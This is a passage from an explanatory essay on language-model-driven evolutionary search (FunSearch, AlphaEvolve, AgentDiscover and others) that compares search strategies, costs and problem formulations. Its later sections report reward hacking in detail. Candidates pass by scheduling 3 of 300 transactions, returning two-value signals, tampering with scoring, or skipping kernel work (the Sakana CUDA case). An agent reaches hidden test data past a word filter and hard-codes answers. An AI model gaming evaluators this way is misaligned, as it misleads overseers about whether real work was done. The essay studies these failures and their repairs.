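As with the hexagons, even a perfect search could establish only one of the two bounds in this problem. AlphaEvolve's distribution proves that the lowest possible peak is at most 1.5053. To prove a lower bound, mathematicians need an argument that covers every distribution, and the best such argument before AlphaEvolve gave 1.28. In many of the 67 problems, only one of the two bounds suited AlphaEvolve. Part of setting up a problem is therefore choosing the bound that examples can prove.

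The choice of score also affects how easily a search can make progress. Another of the problems is to arrange cylinders so that each one touches all the others. The obvious score, the number of pairs that touch, gives the search little guidance. Two cylinders touch at only one exact distance, so nearly every small adjustment leaves the count unchanged, even if it brings them closer to touching. Georgiev and colleagues instead used a score based on the distances between the cylinders. If two cylinders are half a unit apart, moving one a tenth of a unit towards the other improves this score. The search became faster and more successful, although a perfect arrangement is the same under both scores.

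Some less obvious choices also helped. When the researchers wanted a rule that worked for every size, they got better results by showing AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions for small sizes only. They suspect that having less data encourages more fundamental ideas. Results also improved when a run covered related problems, such as the same geometric question with different numbers of points and dimensions, because a method that does well on one is often a good start on the next.

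AlphaEvolve's results depended heavily on the advice in the prompt. The system always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and insightful advice almost always led to significantly better results. Georgiev and colleagues observed that it keeps the gist of the advice and gets as much out of it as it can. Bad advice could presumably hold a search back for the same reason.

### The Nikodym hint

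The clearest example of a prompt's effect concerns Nikodym sets. In the nine-point grid from the last section, a set of points is a Nikodym set if every point in the grid lies on a line whose other two points belong to the set. The five points with at least one coordinate equal to 0 form such a set. For example, (1,1) is outside the set but lies on a line with (0,2) and (2,0), which are in it. No smaller set works, because every member must lie on a line that is entirely inside the set, one such line is not enough, and two different lines cover at least five points.

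The general problem uses a larger grid with q values for each coordinate, and the aim is to leave out as many of the q² points as possible. When q is the square of a prime, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points.

Georgiev and colleagues first gave AlphaEvolve this problem without any hints, and it found only sets that left out on the order of q log q points. They then reran the experiment and told it in the prompt that a set leaving out about q<sup>3/2</sup> points was possible. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a small fixed fraction of q<sup>3/2</sup> points, and it eventually found several different constructions that left out about q<sup>3/2</sup>. For q = 10,201 (101²), q<sup>3/2</sup> is about 1,030,000 and q log q is about 94,000, so the difference is large even though these formulas ignore constant factors.

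The hint gave a size but no construction. Perhaps it led the model to abandon a type of construction that could never reach that size. It may also have helped the model recall the published constructions from its training data. Georgiev and colleagues describe the effect as curious and do not test either explanation.

For an open problem, nobody knows which size is possible, so nobody can give this hint with confidence. A researcher could still try telling the system that a conjectured size is achievable. In another experiment, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve hints from a relevant paper and asked it to reproduce the paper's complicated construction as code. It did so in a few hundred iterations, and its result was slightly better than the original for small primes.

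### Davis's criticism of FunSearch

The question of credit came up as soon as FunSearch appeared. A *Nature* news headline said that DeepMind's AI had outdone human mathematicians on an unsolved problem, and DeepMind predicted on its blog that the method would help with society's pressing scientific and engineering challenges. The computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations* (2024) that the system deserved much less excitement.

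Davis pointed out that people had written the skeleton, the evaluator and the starting function. Nothing in the language model's prompt mentioned cap sets, so even an AI with the superhuman mathematical ability to solve the cap set problem outright, Davis argued, would have had no chance to do so in its place. Jordan Ellenberg, the mathematician on the team, noticed in FunSearch's code the symmetry that led to the best bound, and Davis gave him 99.99% of the credit for it.

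Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best when a problem has a fast evaluator, a score that reflects small improvements, and a skeleton with one part left to evolve. Davis suspected that it works only under these conditions, and added that the skeleton must be able to produce a good answer once it has the right function. People can rarely be sure of this beforehand. The cap set skeleton ranks all the vectors at the start and never revises the ranking. If no ranking had led to a large set, FunSearch would not have found one even with a million samples. Davis also noted that the paper does not list the other problems the team tried, so readers cannot tell how selectively the four reported ones were chosen.

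One of FunSearch's own experiments shows that the language model proposed useful changes to the code even though it had no knowledge of the problem. For the admissible sets described in the last section, Romera-Paredes and colleagues replaced the model with handwritten rules for changing the function. The rules needed more than a million changes to get within 800 points of the best possible score. With the model, FunSearch's best run started 1,161 points below that score and was 468 below it after 840 calls to the model.

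Several of these objections don't apply to AlphaEvolve. Its prompt describes the problem, it can rewrite a whole program, and Georgiev and colleagues reported their failures along with their successes. The human contribution may still be large even though set-up took only hours per problem, because quick decisions can be important. An expert may decide in ten minutes to score cylinders by distance instead of by contacts, and that choice may determine whether the run succeeds. Davis's forecast has held up less well than the criticism. Davis called FunSearch one of the most niche and least promising ways of applying AI to mathematics, but the method has since spread to data centres, chip design and quantum circuits.

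### Simple methods with the same set-up

To find out how much the search method matters, researchers have to give different methods the same problem in the same form. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this with two very simple methods. One is independent sampling, which generates many programs from the task description alone and keeps the best. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran without errors, asks for a new batch, and repeats. It favours high-scoring programs only when it picks the winner at the end.

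They compared these simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source relative of AlphaEvolve with dozens of settings, on nine mathematical problems from the original AlphaEvolve study. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models and cost $20 per problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. Because the simple methods can generate many programs at once, they finished in one to three hours, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve.

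Gideoni and colleagues then changed the formulation of one problem. The problem is to find how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves, can both stop taking negative values. The best published bound was 0.3523, and AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved it to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem to make it easier to optimize and to allow a larger class of functions. All three methods they ran reached 0.3482 for the same $20. This further improvement was almost twenty times as large as the one from search under the old formulation.

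Prompts also mattered. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square contains a good deal of expertise. It gives the best known score, suggests placing larger circles towards the centre, and names suitable optimization routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the difference is a reason for caution when comparing systems that each use their own prompt.

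The simple methods also did well on two other kinds of task. Both beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming tasks in combinatorial optimization, and the batch method beat AIDE, a specialized system, in six of ten machine-learning competitions. A fourth test was to design sequences of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. Every automated search did worse on this test than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The evaluator had tested each design on so few questions that the apparent winners were often lucky.

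AlphaEvolve's search may still be useful despite these results. Gideoni and colleagues could not run AlphaEvolve itself, and they ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem. AlphaEvolve's published results were still better than the batch method's on five of the nine problems, though AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge. The gap was biggest on the problem of placing balls around a central ball in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve placed 593 balls and none of the $20 runs placed more than 438.

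### Thirty search strategies

In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) broke two complex search systems into components to see which ones helped. A "harness" is the set of rules that decides which earlier programs the model sees and how many new ones it writes. The researchers tested 30 harnesses on 12 model-problem combinations (four language models and three problems), generating more than 3.1 million candidates.

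Gupta and colleagues' baseline always asks the model to modify the best program found so far. With the two smallest models, for example, it requests 16 variations, continues from the best program, and repeats this 100 times. They then added components one by one until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, including its islands and its archive of different types of program.

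They compared the best of five runs of each strategy with the best of five baseline runs, resampling the baseline runs many times. The top strategy starts from a randomly chosen earlier program 20% of the time and from the best one otherwise. It beat the baseline on a majority of the 12 combinations in 91% of the resampled comparisons. But the best of 30 strategies will often look good by luck. After correcting for the number of strategies, the p-value was 0.68, so the result gives no real evidence that this strategy is better in general. The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last, beating the baseline on a majority of the combinations in only 3% of the comparisons.

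Some components did help in particular cases. Returning to random earlier programs improved results for the smallest model on circle packing. It also helped the two largest models on the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The same component lowered scores in other cases.

Since no strategy was reliably best, Gupta and colleagues tried choosing one during the search. They started 12 runs with different strategies and kept the best five after a quarter of the search, two at the halfway point, and one for the last quarter. This adds up to the equivalent of five complete runs. The average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five baseline runs and 82.49% for five runs of a strategy picked at random.

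This study cannot show whether evolution is better than independent sampling, because its baseline already builds on its own best program. Five runs per strategy could also be too few to detect a modest advantage.

### Why the number of candidates is a poor measure of cost

Most published comparisons rest on even fewer runs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary systems on five tasks, 40 times each, and found that the ranking often depended on the number of runs. One task, Cloudcast, is to plan cheap data transfers between cloud regions. A system called EvoX ranked last on it by the expected result of a single run, but first by the best result of 40. Researchers who ran each system only once could easily have named the wrong winner.

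In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same group used the logs of 600 runs to count tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write and that providers charge for. Producing a candidate by evolutionary search took between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task. An independent sample took between 4,000 and 6,000.

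An evolutionary candidate uses more tokens than an independent sample mainly because its prompt is longer. An independent sample needs only the task description. An evolutionary prompt also includes the program to be edited and a selection of earlier ones, and both get longer as the run goes on. Some systems also call the model to review their progress, and failed calls have to be repeated. Suppose an evolutionary candidate uses 30,000 tokens and an independent sample uses 5,000. Comparing equal numbers of candidates, 8,000 from each method, would then give evolution 240 million tokens and sampling 40 million. Evolutionary systems also differ from one another. On the Heilbronn problem, a candidate from AdaEvolve cost 1.9 times as much as one from OpenEvolve.

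The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling. Each range covers the three evolutionary systems. The last column comes from smaller follow-up studies with other models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal candidates | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Another model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
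| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling of model requests | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini and equal tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23 to 28%. Oved and colleagues think editing helps more on the Heilbronn problem because a good program can keep improving for a long time, while on the other tasks a fresh attempt is almost as good.

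They conclude that the advantage of evolutionary search is often an artefact of accounting, but in their own results, counting tokens made a fairly small difference. Evolution's average advantage was 9% with equal numbers of candidates and 7% with equal tokens. Discarding a program that had scored five times the baseline on transaction scheduling while skipping most of the work changed the results much more. Without it, the margins on four of the five tasks were small by either measure.

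A small margin can still matter to someone looking for a record. The best circle packings in these runs had a total radius of about 2.636, and a result 4% lower would be about 2.53. By comparison, the record for eleven hexagons has moved by half a percent since 2015. For a company that wants a decent schedule by the afternoon, a 4% improvement may well not justify the more complicated system.

Oved and colleagues also had too few independent samples to compare the two methods over the full evolutionary runs, so the comparison used only about a fifth of those runs. At that budget, sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks but evolution was still improving, so evolution's advantage is probably bigger with a larger budget.

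On Cloudcast, evolutionary search did about as well as sampling with GPT-5 mini, a small model, but was more than 50% ahead with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The value of evolutionary search therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

### Strategies that respond to the search

The fixed strategies that Gupta and colleagues tested were hard to tell apart from a simple baseline, but choosing among them during the run helped. Two other studies suggest that a search method can make a larger difference if it adapts to what happens during the run.

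*Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CostAda, a system that accounts for the price of each step. Suppose a short edit and a long one both raise the score by 0.03, but the long one costs six times as much. A method based only on scores would credit them equally. CostAda gives the short edit more credit, and the difference grows as the money runs out.

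A search can lose much of its potential improvement by ignoring cost. Suppose there are ten lines of research, and every step on any of them improves the score by the same amount. One line costs $1 a step and the others cost $10. The cheap line can't be identified from scores alone, so in the worst case a method that ignores cost can achieve no more than about 20% of the best achievable total. Only a tenth of its steps can be expected to go to the cheap line, and the rest cost ten times as much. Real searches are rarely this lopsided, but on eight benchmarks with two models, CostAda finished ahead of every competing method in all 16 combinations. In 13 of them, it matched the strongest competitor's final score with half the budget or less.

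Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, went further and let a language model run the search. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a fixed procedure decides which earlier programs the model sees. AgentDiscover puts a coding agent in charge, which is a language model that can write and run code and use other tools. It works like this:

1. The agent reads the task and a short briefing, which includes a target score to beat.
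2. It looks through a database of every earlier candidate, with its score, the idea behind it and the programs it came from.
3. It runs its own experiments and writes a new candidate, along with a prediction of the score.
4. A separate server runs the evaluator and returns the score and the remaining distance to the target.
5. When the agent gets stuck, or its record of the session becomes expensive to reread, it writes down a lesson and stops. A new agent starts with an empty memory and the same database.

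The database makes familiar strategies easy to use. For example, a single query returns the best candidate for each idea, which is essentially what MAP-Elites does. The agent can use such a rule, combine it with others or ignore it. Starting again with a new agent also seems to help the search escape dead ends. After more than five candidates in a row without improvement, a restart raised both the chance of a new best score and the size of the gain.

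In one test, the systems had to speed up a program for a simulated processor, a task from an Anthropic hiring test. All of them used Claude Opus 5 and the same evaluator. The table shows how many processor cycles the best program needed, so lower is better.

| System | After spending $25 on the model | After $50 | After $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
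| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the others did with $100. With equal spending, it also beat OpenEvolve and EvoX on each of five past contests from the programming site AtCoder, and its programs would have placed first among the original human competitors in all five.

On eleven further tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat all its competitors, but the limit was 100 submitted candidates instead of a sum of money. Limiting submissions makes the comparison weaker, for the reason Oved and colleagues give. The problem is worse here because the agent can run many experiments before it submits anything.

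CORAL also lets agents direct the search. It beat OpenEvolve and EvoX on all five AtCoder contests and AgentDiscover on one, but on the processor task it did worse than EvoX at every budget in the table. Putting an agent in charge therefore doesn't guarantee a better result. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to the fresh starts and the database, which keep the cost of each step down.

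It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from choosing a better strategy. The agent can test an idea and fix its mistakes before submitting the program to the evaluator, while the older systems usually submit the model's first attempt. Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not analyse which strategies their agents used. They ran each main comparison only once, so the narrow wins could be luck, though the large lead on the processor task is less likely to be.

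### Evaluator, search space, model and search method

The parts that produce a discovery depend on one another, so the credit can't be divided into percentages. A better formulation yields no discovery until a search uses it, and even the best model can't improve its results with an evaluator that registers no progress. The comparisons do show how much the result changes when people replace one part and keep the others.

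The best evidence that the search space matters is the bound that fell from 0.3521 to 0.3482 under a new formulation, regardless of the search method. This is a single problem, chosen by people who expected the formulation to matter, but few other experiments separate the effect of the formulation from that of the search method so cleanly.

Researchers have measured the evaluator less than any other part of the setup. Georgiev and colleagues report that the distance score worked better for the cylinders, but they do not say by how much. Nobody has compared 30 evaluators for one problem the way Gupta and colleagues compared 30 strategies. The evaluator is also hard to isolate because it determines what kind of object a program has to return, so Gideoni and colleagues had to change it in order to change the search space.

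The data from Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model can matter far more than the strategy, at least among small models. With the same baseline strategy on the Heilbronn problem, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 24.5%, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.1%, and a 20-billion-parameter model scored 91.3%, even though the largest of the three wrote only a fifth as many candidates. Their best schedule for switching between strategies raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score to about 36%. A 120-billion-parameter model did no better than the 20-billion-parameter one, but it had half as many attempts.

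The search method seems to matter most when a solution needs a long series of improvements. That would explain the results on the Heilbronn problem. It also fits the tests by Novikov and colleagues, in which evolution clearly helped with matrix multiplication and with placing balls around a central ball. When a good model comes close to the best answer in one attempt, the method can add little. In AgentDiscover, the model makes most of the decisions that a fixed procedure used to make, so a stronger model should improve the search as well as the candidates.

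In all of these experiments, people wrote the evaluator and chose the formulation. AgentDiscover's agents can change their strategy, write their own tools and drop an idea that isn't working, but they cannot change what counts as a solution. That rule protects the score from tampering, but it would also have kept them from making the change that lowered the bound to 0.3482.

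## What goes wrong when a high score is not a good answer?

A search returns the candidate with the highest score, whether or not that candidate solves the problem. An *evaluator exploit* is a candidate that scores well without doing what its evaluator is meant to measure. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking, but nobody has to intend it, because a procedure that keeps whatever scores well will also keep exploits.

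Hexagon packing illustrates the three main faults an evaluator can have. First, it may omit a requirement. If the evaluator did not check for overlaps, the highest-scoring packing would be eleven hexagons in the same place, inside an outer hexagon with a side of 1. Second, it may measure inaccurately. The evaluator described earlier tolerates violations of up to a millionth of a unit, so an improvement of about that size may come entirely from the tolerance. Third, it may measure the wrong quantity. The packing with the shortest outer side could have hexagons at such awkward angles that a tile factory would lose more in cutting time than it saved in material.

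These faults do little harm when somebody compares five ordinary solutions. A search through thousands of candidates makes each of them worse.

### How search selects for errors

Suppose the quality of candidates follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A perfect evaluator would pick the best of 1,000 candidates, which would have an expected quality of about 3.24. Now suppose each score is the candidate's quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the expected highest score is about 1.41 × 3.24, or 4.6. On average, half of a high score comes from error, because quality and error vary equally, so the winner's expected quality is only about 2.3.

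| Candidates | Expected highest score | Expected quality of that candidate | Expected quality with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search still finds better candidates in this example, but the winner's score overstates its quality by a growing amount. The example also assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large errors rare. If a few errors are enormous, the candidate with the largest error will win, and its quality may be no better than average.

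An exploit works like a very large error. Suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit and exploits outscore all other candidates. The chance that 8,000 independent candidates include no exploit is 0.9999<sup>8000</sup>, or about 45%, so the search has about a 55% chance of returning one. With 100 candidates, the chance of returning an exploit is about 1%.

In the token-cost study by Oved and colleagues, each system generated 8,000 candidates per task. Candidates in an evolutionary search are not independent, because once the search finds an exploit, it prompts the language model for variations on it. In the worst of their runs on transaction scheduling, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level.

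If the score measures the wrong quantity, the damage may appear only late in the search. Smoothing a noisy recording improves it at first by removing noise, but too much smoothing also removes real detail. A score for smoothness keeps rising in both stages. A stronger search will therefore ruin the recording, while a weak one may stop when smoothing is still improving it.

### Three transactions out of 300

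Those 69 programs exploited a missing requirement in the scorer. The task was to schedule 300 transactions, but the scorer measured throughput without checking that all 300 were scheduled. The highest-scoring program from one system, AdaEvolve, scheduled only three and scored about 21,300, whereas the best complete schedule scored about 4,400. Judged by score alone, AdaEvolve had beaten independent sampling by a factor of five.

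Oved and colleagues then re-ran the leading programs from both methods and rejected any that did not schedule all 300 transactions. AdaEvolve had been far ahead of the other two systems, but its advantage over sampling fell to 2%. OpenEvolve's advantage fell from 14% to 2%, while EvoX's stayed at 4% because all its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

Only three of 120 evolutionary runs ended with the exploit, an incomplete schedule, as their best program. A researcher who did a single run would probably not have seen it. But at that rate, someone who keeps the best result of 40 runs has a 64% chance of keeping an exploit.

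The same audit covered the other four tasks in the study:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast (data transfers) | No data delivered | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A false transfer price | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling of model requests | 2% of requests answered | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | No invalid result | 0 of 120 |
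| Heilbronn problem | No invalid result | 0 of 120 |

The two mathematical tasks avoided this problem because their evaluators check the whole output, including whether every point lies inside the triangle. A mathematical problem also comes with a complete list of its requirements, whereas someone writing an evaluator for a scheduler has to remember to check that it schedules anything.

### A signal that scores better than the right answer

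Farahbakhsh and colleagues found similar faults when they adapted evaluators from earlier work to test AgentDiscover. One task was to reorder a table so that a language model could reuse its work from one row to the next. The evaluator did not check that the output contained the original rows, so a program that discarded the table and returned many copies of one long row scored 0.994. The best valid reordering scored 0.737.

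In the signal-processing task, a program receives a noisy signal and must recover the clean one, which the evaluator keeps hidden. The score goes up if the output rarely changes direction and correlates well with the clean signal. But the evaluator did not check the output's length, and one candidate program returned only two values. Two values can't change direction, and they correlate perfectly with any other two that move the same way. This candidate scored 0.9259, higher than any real solution in the study.

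Checking the length removed that exploit but exposed a problem with the score itself. The clean signal oscillates, so it loses points for changing direction. A program that returned the exact answer would score 0.727, and an output that is too smooth can score higher.

All five systems in the comparison scored higher than a perfect recovery of the signal would, with best programs ranging from 0.729 for OpenEvolve to 0.795 for AgentDiscover. AgentDiscover's first place on this task is therefore weak evidence that it removes noise well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues knew about the problem but kept the formula so that their scores would remain comparable with earlier ones. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means the next system will probably optimize the same wrong quantity.

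### Functions that are negative between the test points

Mathematical evaluators can also go wrong when they measure inaccurately. In their study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" caused partly by how evaluators tested whether a function was positive. A program can't test a function at infinitely many points, so the simplest evaluator tests it at a finite number.

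Suppose an evaluator checks that a function is never negative by testing it at every tenth from 0 to 1. The function (x − 0.4)(x − 0.5) passes because it equals zero at 0.4 and 0.5 and is positive at the other nine points, but at 0.45 it equals −0.0025. Testing every hundredth would catch this function but would miss (x − 0.44)(x − 0.45). Few functions that a person writes would happen to dip below zero only between the test points. But if the dips improve the score, a search will select functions that have them.

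Something similar happened on the first problem the team tried, which depends on the areas under certain curves. The evaluator estimated these areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that caused errors in the estimate and produced an impossibly high score. The researchers knew the score was impossible because mathematicians had already proved that the true value cannot exceed 0.411, but on a problem without a proven limit, they might mistake a false record for a discovery.

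### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case of a company announcing exploits as results is from February 2025. Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, had built a system that combined language models with evolutionary search to write faster CUDA kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on NVIDIA graphics processors. The system scored each kernel by its speed relative to the standard version in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speedup of 1.34 times over 250 tasks, and speedups of up to 381 times on individual operations.

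Outside analysts could not confirm the performance gains Sakana AI announced. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes a statement from later that month in which the company said the system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, along with other exploits in the tasks themselves. Sakana apologised, tightened the evaluator and promised a revised paper. It had already looked for exploits before the announcement and thrown out some early results because kernels were reusing output from a previous PyTorch run.

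In September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) published the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a new version of the system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the standard collection of such problems, and got an average speedup of 3.13x. When they removed nearly 90 tasks they considered flawed, the average fell to 1.49x.

Some of the flawed tasks rewarded kernels that gave the right output. One task ends with softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. Each list in this task contains a single number, so the output is always 1, whatever the long calculation before it produces. A kernel that skipped the calculation and returned 1 ran 124 times as fast as the standard version. In another task, the standard version multiplies by a matrix that is zero everywhere except on its diagonal, but it still processes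 every entry. A kernel that used only the diagonal was 51 times as fast. That speedup was real, but it was mostly due to the inefficiency of the standard version.

Lange and colleagues also built a stricter benchmark, which checks each kernel with several input sizes and starting conditions. The best kernels on it were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's. Each search still measured speed on only one input size. For two simple operations, the advantage shrank on other sizes, but a kernel for a more complex part of an image-recognition network kept its advantage.

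### Repairs and their limits

Adding a full validity check works well as a fix for a missing requirement when the requirements are explicit, as in circle packing, but an evaluator can only check what its author thought of. KernelBench compares each kernel's output with the correct output on random inputs. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a kernel that coordinated its parallel threads incorrectly and still passed. The random inputs varied the numbers but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory.

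Exact arithmetic can remove measurement errors, but it is slower. For one problem about functions and their Fourier transforms, Georgiev and colleagues tried a fast evaluator that used ordinary rounded numbers and a slower, more reliable one that used fractions. A common compromise is to search with a fast test and check the winners more carefully. The team did this when measuring the size of polynomials around a circle, using few test points during the search and more afterwards. The careful check will reject a false winner, but only after the search has spent time on it.

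A theorem can sometimes replace exact arithmetic. For the record arrangement of 593 balls around a central one, the evaluator added up all the overlaps between balls. Because of rounding, this total would rarely be exactly zero, but once it was below about 10<sup>−20</sup>, a simple argument was enough to prove that a valid arrangement existed nearby. Another option is to restrict the search to candidates that are easy to measure. For their failed first problem, Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only staircase functions with fixed step widths. A program can calculate the area under a staircase exactly, so irregular functions could no longer score well because of errors in the estimate.

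Hidden test data helps when candidates might fit the test instead of the problem, but keeping it hidden can be difficult. One of AgentDiscover's tasks is to balance an unseen workload across processors. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the workload data away from the agent, but the programs it submitted could still reach the data when the evaluator ran them. A filter for suspicious words in the code did not stop this. The agent also learned about the data through the feedback on its submissions, and later programs contained answers prepared in advance. These raised the score from 0.153, the best honest result, to 0.201. Farahbakhsh and colleagues then moved the private data out of the environment where the programs run and stopped showing the agent what the programs printed. Even perfectly secret test data can't expose a requirement that the evaluator lacks, because the same evaluator scores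 the results on that data.

Some candidates interfere with the scoring process. If the candidate and the scorer run in the same process, the candidate may be able to alter the calculation or report its own score. On the signal-processing task, where programs that don't tamper with scoring score below 1, one candidate scored 200 million this way. The remedy is to run the candidate separately, accept only its proposed solution, and calculate the score somewhere it can't reach. This prevents tampering, but the ranking will still be wrong if the scoring formula is wrong.

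Re-running only the winners takes little computing time. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have beaten the best valid one so far, which meant about six programs per run instead of 200. Re-running also corrects well for random error. In the earlier calculation, a second measurement of the winner would average 2.3 instead of 4.6, so the exaggeration would disappear, but the winner would be no better. Finding a better one requires more accurate scores during the search. Measuring each of the 1,000 candidates four times and averaging the scores would raise the winner's expected quality to about 2.9. Using the same computing time to measure 4,000 candidates once each would raise it only to about 2.6.

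Repeating a measurement does not help if the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. In the Cloudcast task, the simulator calculated the price of a transfer plan from network data in the candidate's submission instead of from the original network. Some plans delivered everything but appeared to cost a fraction of their true price. Re-running them gave the same false price, and only a comparison with the original network revealed the error.

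### Is repairing an evaluator a well-structured problem?

KernelBench shows how long repairs to an evaluator can go on. Sakana removed one exploit before its announcement and found others afterwards. In July 2025, *Kevin*, a paper on training a model to write kernels, listed several more changes to the benchmark. One was to run the candidate before the standard version. The evaluator had been running the standard version first, so a kernel that did only part of the work could pass with leftover results. Many test inputs were also so small that the fixed time needed to start a kernel made up much of its measured time.

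The same month, *CUDA-L1* (2025) reported an apparent 18-fold speedup from kernels that distorted the timing but did the calculation no faster. It warns that people often have to inspect the code carefully to notice such exploits. By March 2026, *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for graphics processors, had grouped the exploits it observed into three families and built a defence against each. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Ascend AI chips, includes such defences in its specification instead of leaving them to a later review.

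These repairs are worthwhile because each one rules out exploits that had worked before. But in most cases, people wrote down the requirement only after a search had produced a suspicious result and somebody had worked out what was wrong with it. The requirement that a kernel do its own calculation, for example, is obvious in hindsight.

In Simon's terms, repairing an evaluator is a problem with no mechanical test for solutions. To confirm that an evaluator has no exploits left, a program would need to recognise every candidate that scores well without solving the problem, and a program that could do this would already be the correct evaluator. The search is very good at generating possible exploits, but someone who knows the task's purpose still has to decide which of them are exploits.

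Some of the work can be mechanical. Before a search starts, its designers can score an empty schedule, a constant output and, where they have one, the exact answer. The first two should do badly, and nothing should beat the third. These checks would have exposed both the missing transactions and the signal-processing formula. Every known exploit can also become a permanent test. The problem also affects how well-structured the repair is. For circle packing, the definition settles what the evaluator must check, but the requirements for a useful kernel depend on where people will run it, and those conditions change.

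A program could also flag scores that look too good, but a rule that rejected them automatically would reject discoveries as well. A surprising score does not show whether the evaluator or the person is wrong. Georgiev and colleagues studied an inequality about polynomials with two adjustable coefficients, and they believed they knew every pair of coefficients for which it always holds. They used AlphaEvolve to search for polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but for some pairs it found none. The evaluator was correct, and the researchers had overlooked the consequences of one of the problem's conditions, that the roots of each polynomial add up to zero. They corrected their conjecture, and another mathematician, Tang, later proved the two new inequalities it contained.

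## Does a proof checker turn mathematics into search?

AlphaEvolve found no polynomial that violated the corrected conjecture described at the end of the last section. The conjecture still needed Tang's proof, because it covers infinitely many polynomials and a search can score only finitely many.

A *proof checker* is software that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. It lets a machine test arguments as well as mathematical objects. A system might then search for proofs the way AlphaEvolve searches for packings, by proposing thousands and keeping one that passes.

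A numerical test is a poor substitute for a proof. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) collects 113 mostly unsolved problems whose answers a program can check without a proof, partly because formal verification is hard to scale. Many of the tasks ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians know only as a decimal, and the program accepts a formula that agrees to as many as 20 digits. Wang and colleagues count such a match as a strong conjecture. They are right to be cautious because numbers can agree very closely without being equal. For example, e<sup>π√163</sup> differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth.

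### Simon on theorem proving

Simon discussed the search for a proof in formal logic as a seemingly extreme case of a well-structured problem. A mechanical proof checker meets his first condition, a definite test that a machine can apply. The search doesn't involve an outside world that could behave unexpectedly, and its basic steps take little computation.

His doubts concerned the problem space. If it contains only correctly written formulas, the solver cannot consider a half-formed expression. If it allows only valid inferences, the solver cannot work backwards from something it has not yet proved. The bigger difficulty is that a problem space must be able to represent any knowledge the solver can acquire.

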